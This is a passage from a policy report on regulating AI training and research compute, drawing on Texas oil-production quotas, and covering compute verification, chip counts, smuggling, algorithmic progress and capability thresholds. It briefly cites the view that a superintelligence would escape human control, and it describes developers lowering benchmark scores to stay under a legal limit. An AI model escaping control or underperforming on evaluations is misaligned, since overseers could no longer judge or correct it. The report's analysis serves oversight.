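Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not need access to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would take only minor changes to existing equipment, but they report no trial of the design. A group of 128 H100s at half speed could complete about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year on its own, so the limit could support a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴. Scher and Thiergart also warn that methods of training across slow connections are improving.

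Under a research cap, the company could divide the chips it had assigned to customers into groups like these. It could then use them for small experiments but not for a large run, regardless of what it recorded in its logs. Customers might get worse service if future models need faster connections between groups.

An auditor could also use network taps to copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with repeated computation and physical monitoring, so that neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of the same design, does not cover data centers that the auditor doesn't know about.

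Devices built into or attached to chips could give the fullest record of compute use. Many chips already have security features that block unapproved software at startup or keep data secret during processing. Baker and colleagues describe how such features could make a chip log traces of its work for confidential analysis. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can exchange data with. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

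Much of this remains undeveloped. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* reported in April 2026 that hardware-rooted proof of a computation did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both the built-in features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress, and that some existing chips might need replacing. Companies have fewer resources than states and depend on the regulator's courts, so a national regulator could use a device that would not satisfy the United States and China in a treaty.

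### Electricity as a meter

An electricity bill may be the closest equivalent to a pipeline receipt, because every operation uses power and the utility or grid connection is outside the company, much as a pipeline was. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, auditors first confirm samples of the declared work by re-running them. They then estimate how much power all the declared work should have used and compare it with readings from sensors in the data center. Power use above the estimate could indicate undeclared work.

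Suppose the declared jobs explain 90% of the power that a site with 10,000 H100s used in a month, and the other 10% went into undeclared computing. That would be 720,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for a run of 10²⁵ but enough to exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling. The test is only as good as the estimate of how much power the declared jobs should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Kimpson reports that, in related work, re-running the declared jobs sharply reduced how much compute could be hidden in the power figures.

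Until sensors and estimates improve, inspectors can do some of the verification. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as visits to count chips and security cameras to ensure none leave, can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes with companies that volunteer. A government could go further and require logs, sample re-runs and power readings for a year before any cap took effect. Companies would have less reason to misreport that year, and the errors auditors found would show how tight a cap they could enforce.

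## Chip and data-center counts: compute outside the regulator's reach

Inspectors can check a company's chips only if they know where the chips are and have the right to visit them. Researchers have traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner, and because few companies can make these chips, a regulator could count nearly every new one. But a cap set by one country would not bind developers elsewhere. The United States has run into this problem with both chips and oil. It has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but some chips have still reached China. In 1959 it restricted oil imports, partly because limits on domestic production had made foreign oil more attractive.

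### Who owns the chips and where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch's totals measure capacity, so the figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies, counted as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

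Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

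AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Their cloud providers therefore hold independent records of their use, much as pipeline companies did for oil producers. Google's own AI laboratory presumably runs mostly on its parent company's chips, so no outside company holds a similar record of its use. Google also competes with Anthropic, so a regulator that relied on Google's records of Anthropic's use would have to check them.

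The ownership figures are estimates from sales revenue, company statements and analysts' reports. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% (*Changelog*, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten expect about as many chips to remain unaccounted for. A government could get more accurate figures by ordering Nvidia and its resellers to hand over their sales records.

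Customs records roughly show where AI compute is located. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. More than a quarter of the world's AI compute is therefore outside the United States, though American companies own some of it.

### Chip factories as the pipeline

Almost every advanced AI chip depends on a few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret.

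Chip suppliers are the closest match to the oil system's pipelines and refineries, and most are independent of the AI developers whose compute use a cap would limit. But a pipeline company measured the oil every time it emptied a tank, whereas a chip leaves the factory once and then computes for years. A regulator could use factory records to list chips, much as it would list oil wells, but it would still need to measure how much each chip computes.

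A register of new chips would soon cover most of the world's compute, because sales are growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued and a regulator started registering every new chip today, unregistered older chips would make up about 40% of all AI compute after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Their share would fall more slowly if the cap reduced demand for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that, if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for unknown sites only once, when the rules begin.

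An American regulator could not run such a register alone, because the most important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, whereas the Railroad Commission had legal authority over the pipelines in its own state. But China depends on the same supply chain. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

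Most treaty and verification proposals focus more on data centers than on chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Seven would send inspectors to data centers and seven would keep a register of chip locations, but only two would cap chip production or restrict exports of chip-making equipment.

### Finding a data center from outside

To find undeclared chips, a regulator would have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts of power. A site that large needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or an office block, so they are much harder to distinguish reliably in satellite images.

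The evidence for that boundary is narrow. It comes from one researcher, Joshua Clymer, whose software for recognising data centers in satellite images identified every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four cases are too few to establish the smallest size a search could find. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimate also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site.

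Electricity records could narrow the search for AI data centers. One study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group within a year or two, but not every site in the second. High power use also does not prove that a building contains AI chips. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of which use far more than 10 megawatts.

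How much the missed sites matter depends on the kind of cap. The table assumes H100s that run at half their peak speed.

| Size of site | Power | Found from outside? | Training compute possible in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Mostly | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much less reliably | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Rarely | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

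A site of 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run, so searches could probably help enforce that ceiling. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be harder to enforce, because a site of 100 H100s could exceed it in less than eight months and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

Small undeclared sites matter less under a cap on a large company's research. If a company with 4 million H100-equivalents may use 600,000 of them for research, an undeclared site of 10,000 would raise its research compute by less than 2%. The company would need dozens of such sites to gain much, and each would need staff, electricity and chips bought from a seller.

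### Three gaps in a national cap

Even if inspectors found every data center, a national cap would not cover all of them. Epoch notes that American companies commonly build data centers in other countries. If a cap applied only to chips in the United States, those companies could move their research abroad. The law could instead count a company's chip-hours worldwide and punish the parent company for a false report. Inspectors would still need the host country's permission to visit a foreign data center, because the regulator would have authority over the company but not the building.

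Rented foreign capacity is harder to count. If an American developer rents chips from a foreign cloud company, the regulator can question the developer, but the usage records belong to a firm outside the regulator's authority. The regulator could require developers to do their research only on clouds whose operators agree to share records. Payments to other providers would then be a warning sign, because renting enough chips to train a frontier model costs too much to go unnoticed in audited accounts.

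Foreign companies can also rent American chips, and nobody seems to know how much compute they get this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online post, puts the amount available to Chinese companies between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot learn how China uses compute without a know-your-customer scheme requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The article estimates that China has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and rented Western capacity. A colleague started from the workloads of Chinese AI companies instead of their chips and got 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

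Foreign rivals that own their chips would not be subject to an American cap. The United States can only withhold chips from them, keep their products out of its market or reach an agreement with their governments. It has tried withholding chips for several years.

### How export controls have leaked

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to count chips that reached China in violation of American export controls. It found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Much smuggling is never discovered, so Epoch estimates that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all of China's compute.

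China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling, although customs statistics can disagree for other reasons. Texas used the same kind of comparison to detect oil overproduction.

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the roughly 20 million in the world. The controls therefore kept most advanced chips away from Chinese buyers, but even a small amount of smuggling can defeat a cap on compute per training run. Even 290,000 H100s at half speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. A single run of that size is unlikely, though, because the smuggled chips are presumably spread over many sites and owners.

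An American developer could probably hide less from an American regulator than this record suggests. Most buyers of smuggled chips were beyond the reach of American courts, but a domestic developer has executives, bank accounts and data centers in the country. Export controls are a better guide to how well the United States could restrain foreign rivals. Export policy can also change faster than smuggling can grow. Official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused after Washington tightened its rules on one chip, but by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China a more advanced one, the H200.

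The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. If American companies could sell H200 chips to China without restriction, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 by its estimate, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt a faster, less precise way of computing.

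### Oil imports and the quota of 1959

Texas also had to compete with producers that its limits did not bind. In the early 1930s, as East Texas flooded the market and the states tried to limit output, an Oklahoma congressman who wanted protection from imports said foreign oil could reach the East Coast for 75 cents a barrel, compared with $1.75 for oil from the middle of the country, according to *Regulation of Oil Imports* (Kellam, 1961). Congress taxed imported crude at 21 cents a barrel in 1932. A federal quota the next year held imports to 4.5% of daily domestic needs, but it ended in 1935 when the Supreme Court struck down the industry codes behind it.

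The problem returned after the Second World War. According to Kahn, the states' production cuts helped keep prices high, which also encouraged American companies to produce oil abroad and refiners to import it. In early 1958, when Texas cut its wells to nine producing days a month, domestic producers blamed imports, which had reached a record of nearly 1.9 million barrels a day, according to Time. Large discoveries in Venezuela and the Middle East would have brought in some foreign oil even without state limits, but the limits widened the price gap between domestic and foreign oil.

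In 1955 Washington asked companies to cut oil imports from outside the Western Hemisphere by 7%. Imports rose anyway, partly because companies that had never imported oil began to do so. Cicchetti and Gillen (1973), in *The Mandatory Oil Import Quota Program*, describe how a second voluntary programme failed between 1957 and 1959. It had no effective penalties, and many companies ignored it. It also covered only crude oil, so importers switched to other products. Imports of unfinished (partly refined) oils rose by 6,700% in a year, presumably from a low base.

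On March 10, 1959, President Eisenhower's *Proclamation 3279* made the limits on oil imports compulsory. It required a federal licence for each importer and held imports east of the Rocky Mountains, including most refined products, to about 9% of demand there. Eisenhower gave national security as the reason, because imports discouraged companies from finding and producing oil at home. In 1962 the government changed the limit to 12.2% of domestic production, so a cut in domestic output also reduced the imports allowed. Foreign producers could no longer simply take the market that Texas gave up.

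The quota exempted oil that arrived overland from Canada or Mexico. To use the exemption, some traders shipped Mexican oil by tanker to Brownsville, Texas, then trucked it across the border into Mexico and straight back. The oil then counted as an overland import and could be shipped on to the East Coast. This lasted until 1971. A compute cap that exempted research done in particular countries could similarly lead developers to route work through those countries on paper.

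A quota on oil worked as well as it did because oil is heavy and comes in through ports. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is an 800-gigabyte file that can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in less than two hours. A percentage limit would also be meaningless for models, because one copy can serve every customer if the company has enough chips to run it.

A government would have more control over companies that sell access to models. It could bar a foreign developer from selling in its market unless the developer stayed under the domestic ceiling, much as the EU imposes obligations on models sold in Europe regardless of where they were trained. That would not stop people from downloading models that foreign developers publish. Nor would it stop a company from importing a partly trained model and finishing it at home, the equivalent of importing unfinished oils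 in 1958. To close that gap, the regulator would have to add the foreign training compute to the model's total, and the foreign developer might refuse to say how much compute it had used.

### The argument over acting alone

The most common objection to an American cap is that China would take the lead. LawAI, a legal research institute, summarizes the argument in a critical commentary: the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that China could at least match the best American models, so the United States has to move faster, and losing the race would be disastrous. Lawfare quotes senators from both parties and technology lobbyists making similar arguments, although its writers reject the idea of a race that must be won at any cost. The lobbyists were mostly arguing against state AI laws, which often require only reports and safety plans. The objection is stronger against a cap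 on research compute, because such a cap is meant to slow research.

Whether the United States would fall behind under a cap depends partly on how many chips each country has. If companies in both countries would otherwise use 66% of their compute for research, a 15% cap would mean the United States needs 4.4 times as much total compute as China to match its research compute. IFP estimates that with unrestricted H200 sales, the United States would have between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much compute as China. Under the cap, that would give it between about a quarter of China's research compute and about 1.5 times as much. These figures cover only chips made in a single year, and counting older chips would favour the United States, but they suggest that a government planning a cap should settle its export policy first.

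Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, reply that a US cap would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

A hypothetical example shows how much of the objection this answers. Suppose half of a Chinese developer's progress comes from its own research and half from following American work. An American cap of 15% cuts the American pace to about 48% of what it was, on the square-root rule used earlier for research compute. The Chinese pace then falls to 50% + 24% = 74%. China has slowed by a quarter, as Lifland and colleagues predict, but it is moving faster than the United States. In a year it would gain about three months of progress at the old American speed. If only a quarter of its progress came from copying, it would gain nearly five. The United States would stay ahead through a one-year cap if its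 lead were larger than that gain, but the lead would shrink, and China's reliance on copying would slow it less as the gap closed. Lifland and colleagues recommend moving from a domestic limit to an international one as early as possible.

Anthropic, which would itself be subject to an American cap, wants the government to widen the American lead over China first, through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It argues that a large lead by 2028 would also make it easier to work with Chinese experts on safety. A bigger lead would make a later slowdown safer for the United States, but tighter controls might make China less willing to join one.

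Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one or two years behind the American ones and concentrating on putting AI into robots, drones and weapons. If China is competing mainly on applications, a cap that moved American chips from research to serving customers would harm America's position less than the objection assumes, since it would free compute for practical uses.

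MIRI proposes that the United States and China adopt limits together. Its researchers expect a superintelligence to escape human control whoever builds it, so a country that stopped alone would still be in danger from the others, and a country that won the race would not be safe either. A joint agreement would also close gaps that one country cannot close alone. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft treaty would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement. It would also halt production at any chip factory that the treaty's inspectors could not track.

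That plan needs two rival governments to accept limits far below what their companies already do, and neither has agreed to one. IFP recommends a smaller step: the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress and prepare ways to verify them. Exchanging chip counts would be a reasonable start, because each government could check the other's figures against factory and customs records before either agreed to a cap.

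## Measured trends: how well training compute tracks capability

Chip counts show how much computing a company can do, but not how capable its models will be. An allowable set in barrels limited much the same thing in 1935 as in 1931, because East Texas crude had changed little. But the capability gained from each FLOP rises every year as researchers find better algorithms and training data. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to about 60 times, so a ceiling on compute per training run that is right today could be far too loose in two years.

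### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs. It fits a scaling law to the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction, with an added date term that treats a newer model as if it were larger and had seen more data than it really had. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year that is usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The study covers only pre-training, and its data end before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

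A later estimate needed a measure of capability that works for both weak and strong models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The three families on their own give 5, 4 and 20, and the confidence intervals together stretch from 1 to 50.

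MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached each score by a given date. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the benchmarks.

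One reader objected that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual scores ran from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The reader attributed this to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. MIRI's researcher recalculated without them and got 16 and 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections stand. MIRI's figures are probably too high, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. But the two ended up close in their forecasts of the least compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year after its release. The researcher forecast a twentieth of the original amount, and the reader about a thirteenth.

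Anson Ho, the lead author of both earlier studies, has since offered a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and reports a criticism that one of the earlier papers wrongly treated all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. If so, the true rate could be up to nine times slower. Low figures also remain in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates of the gain, including the 8.4-month halving and a nine-month halving for image recognition, which is about 2.5 times a year.

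### A ceiling that falls every year

To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower a run ceiling as fast as algorithms and data improve:

ceiling after t years = starting ceiling ÷ gᵗ

where g is the yearly gain. If the regulator leaves the ceiling alone, a run at the limit after t years is worth the starting ceiling multiplied by gᵗ. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP and a gain of 3, a developer could after two years lawfully train a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. With a gain of 6 the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁶, which is well above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws.

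| Yearly gain | What a fixed 10²⁵ ceiling admits after two years, in FLOP of the starting year | Ceiling that would hold capability constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

A monthly order like those Texas issued would lower the compute ceiling by about 9% a month if training efficiency triples each year, and by about 14% if it grows sixfold.

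Mistakes about g compound. If the regulator assumes 3 and the truth is 6, the ceiling is twice as loose as intended after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. Assuming 6 when the truth is 3 makes it too tight by the same factors. The Railroad Commission's errors in forecasting demand did not compound, because it could correct them each month using current stocks and sales.

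The right figure depends partly on whether better models already exist. If the ceiling is below what today's leading models used, as MIRI's 10²⁴ is, developers can imitate those models and train on their output, so the capability they can reach under the ceiling rises at something like the catch-up rate. If the ceiling is level with the frontier, nobody has a better model to copy, and the slower rates probably fit better. A strict ceiling may therefore need to be revised much faster than a loose one.

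The formula also becomes hard to enforce once the ceiling falls to what unmonitored chips can do. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. A constant-capability ceiling that started at 10²⁵ would fall to that level in 2.7 years at a gain of 3, and in 1.7 years at a gain of 6. From then on, a small group could train a prohibited model in a year on unmonitored chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, agrees with the draft that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require limits on AI research too.

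### Whether the gain would last under a ceiling

The arithmetic so far assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute developers are allowed to use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. By its estimates, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more in larger runs. Developers replaced the older LSTM design with the transformer, which today's language models use, and changed the balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

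If most progress comes from algorithms that help only developers with enough compute to use them, a ceiling on training compute would slow it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which all new algorithms are of this kind and capability levels off once compute stops growing. In that case, a regulator could lower the ceiling slowly or leave it alone.

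However, the evidence for such a world is thin, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain, because developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialist firms for the rest. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers who faced a lasting limit might get better at small runs, as university laboratories already do. A regulator should therefore plan for the gain to continue.

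Training compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On the scale that Ho and Denain's team built, leading models gained 0.55 points a year. With compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would have supplied about 0.3 of that, so a cap that froze the size of the largest run would have removed a little under half of the progress. But the team's range for the fixed-compute gain is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share removed could be anywhere from about a tenth to four-fifths.

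### What the total leaves out

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 although it had probably taken less training compute. Each earlier generation had used around 100 times more than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and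 the same $2 million on post-training. A ceiling that declines smoothly would not account for this sudden drop of about nine-tenths in the total. The EU's count includes post-training but weights all FLOPs equally. MIRI's draft treaty handles the problem better by setting a separate, lower limit on post-training.

Epoch expected total training compute to start growing again, because developers were raising post-training compute so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon rival pre-training compute. It forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can only estimate how much compute its training used.

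The largest omission from a count of one training run's compute is the compute used for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These are shares of money rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of the computation was probably higher. The estimates also have wide error bars.

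GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably larger. Capability therefore rose along with research compute, which a research cap would limit, even though the size of the final run, which a run ceiling would limit, probably fell. One case proves little, but this one favours the research cap.

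A model can also become more capable after training by using more compute for each answer. With the same training compute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first. Barnett notes that if longer reasoning made models dangerous, regulators would have to monitor how people run them as well as how developers train them. This might be manageable, because the most dangerous uses may require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

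Finally, a small model's training total can leave out the compute used to train a larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. European rules don't add the teacher's compute to the student's. If a cap did, GPT-5's total would count toward that of every model trained on its output, and almost no newcomer could stay under the limit.

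Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that what followers learn from the leaders probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Followers still have to run their own training, which might take three months, while the leaders keep advancing.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that laws with FLOP thresholds rest on an assumption that was already becoming outdated, that capability comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. Such runs are easy to regulate because they need scarce chips, their results are roughly predictable, and only a few rich companies can afford them. By early 2025, companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs. Good text was also running short. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used around 15 trillion.

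Caputo expects that if progress moves to reasoning and other methods, more companies will reach the frontier by different routes, and a FLOP threshold will miss many of them. The EU can classify a model as risky on other grounds, but its staff cannot evaluate every model, so in practice they would use the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to choose which ones to look at. Caputo wants regulators to demand more transparency and to monitor data, the compute used to run models, and new algorithms.

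Epoch found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller ones. So total training compute is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better, but a better guide to which companies can build one, since a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute still struggles to keep up.

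The main reply, which MIRI gives for its draft treaty, is that a developer can estimate a model's training FLOP in advance but not its capability. MIRI grants that compute tracks capability only roughly, and says the match improves if governments also restrict research on algorithms. Barnett adds that waiting until a model is finished is dangerous. A company can delete the model, but it can hardly prove to a rival government that no copy survives, since the largest openly published models take up only about a terabyte. A government trying to contain a finished model also has far more places to watch, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes a single cluster of a few chips.

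Caputo and MIRI want a compute threshold for different purposes. Caputo is concerned with which models regulators should examine. Regulators can test those models once they are finished, and should trust the tests over the FLOP count when the two disagree. MIRI wants to prevent some models from ever being trained, so regulators need something they can measure before a run. Caputo's critique still matters for a ceiling because it shows that a FLOP limit can go out of date in a single step, but it doesn't offer another quantity that regulators could check beforehand.

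### Limiting capability directly

A law could instead forbid models above a certain level of capability, regardless of how much compute it took to train them. The legislature would then have to choose how to measure capability.

One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

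score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

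Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists the latest results, from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. A legal limit of 165 would have banned Astra and allowed Fable 5.1. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164, and a government worried about AI systems that write their own successors might care most about software. A single score doesn't show this difference, but a law that used several scores would give companies more limits to dispute.

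Small gaps on the scale can also reflect large gaps in ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their scale predicts these horizons fairly well. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another in the scale's original units, and their formula implies that a 0.2-point increase doubles the time horizon. A measurement error of that size could determine whether a model was legal.

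Time horizons would be easier for a legislature to understand. A law could say that no model may complete tasks that take a person a month. But horizons have been growing by about 10 times a year, according to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and one model had already reached at least 16 hours. Longer tasks would take longer to prepare, because somebody has to find out how long a person needs for them.

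Other benchmarks saturate in the same way, some within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, among the hardest tests they had. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the test saturated. Once every strong model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show which of them is over a limit.

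Companies would also have a reason to distort the scores. They now want high scores, and some train their models specifically for the benchmarks, which makes the models look better than they are in ordinary use. Under a legal limit they would want low scores, like the Texas operators who filed tests showing that their wells were weak. Scores depend on the instructions a model gets, the software around it and how long it may reason, so a developer could lower them without changing the model. Testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, for example, would have lowered its reported score by nine points. A regulator would have to run the tests itself and try hard to bring out the model's best performance.

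Capability scores could still help to adjust a limit on compute, as in the proposal to raise or lower companies' minimum shares for safety and customers. But the adjustments should not be automatic. Ho, Denain and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but when progress had not sped up, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

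The scores would be more useful for estimating g, which is how Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them. Suppose the reference model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a year later a developer matches its scores on a broad set of tests with 2.5 × 10²⁴. The gain is 4, so the regulator lowers the ceiling to a quarter of its previous level. It would need many such pairs, because one unusually wasteful or efficient model can distort the result, as the argument over Grok 3 showed. Outside researchers have few pairs because they often don't know how much compute a model took. Ho gives this shortage of good data as the main reason the published estimates vary so much. A regulator could get the missing figures by collecting audited totals from every developer, and it could start before it set any ceiling.
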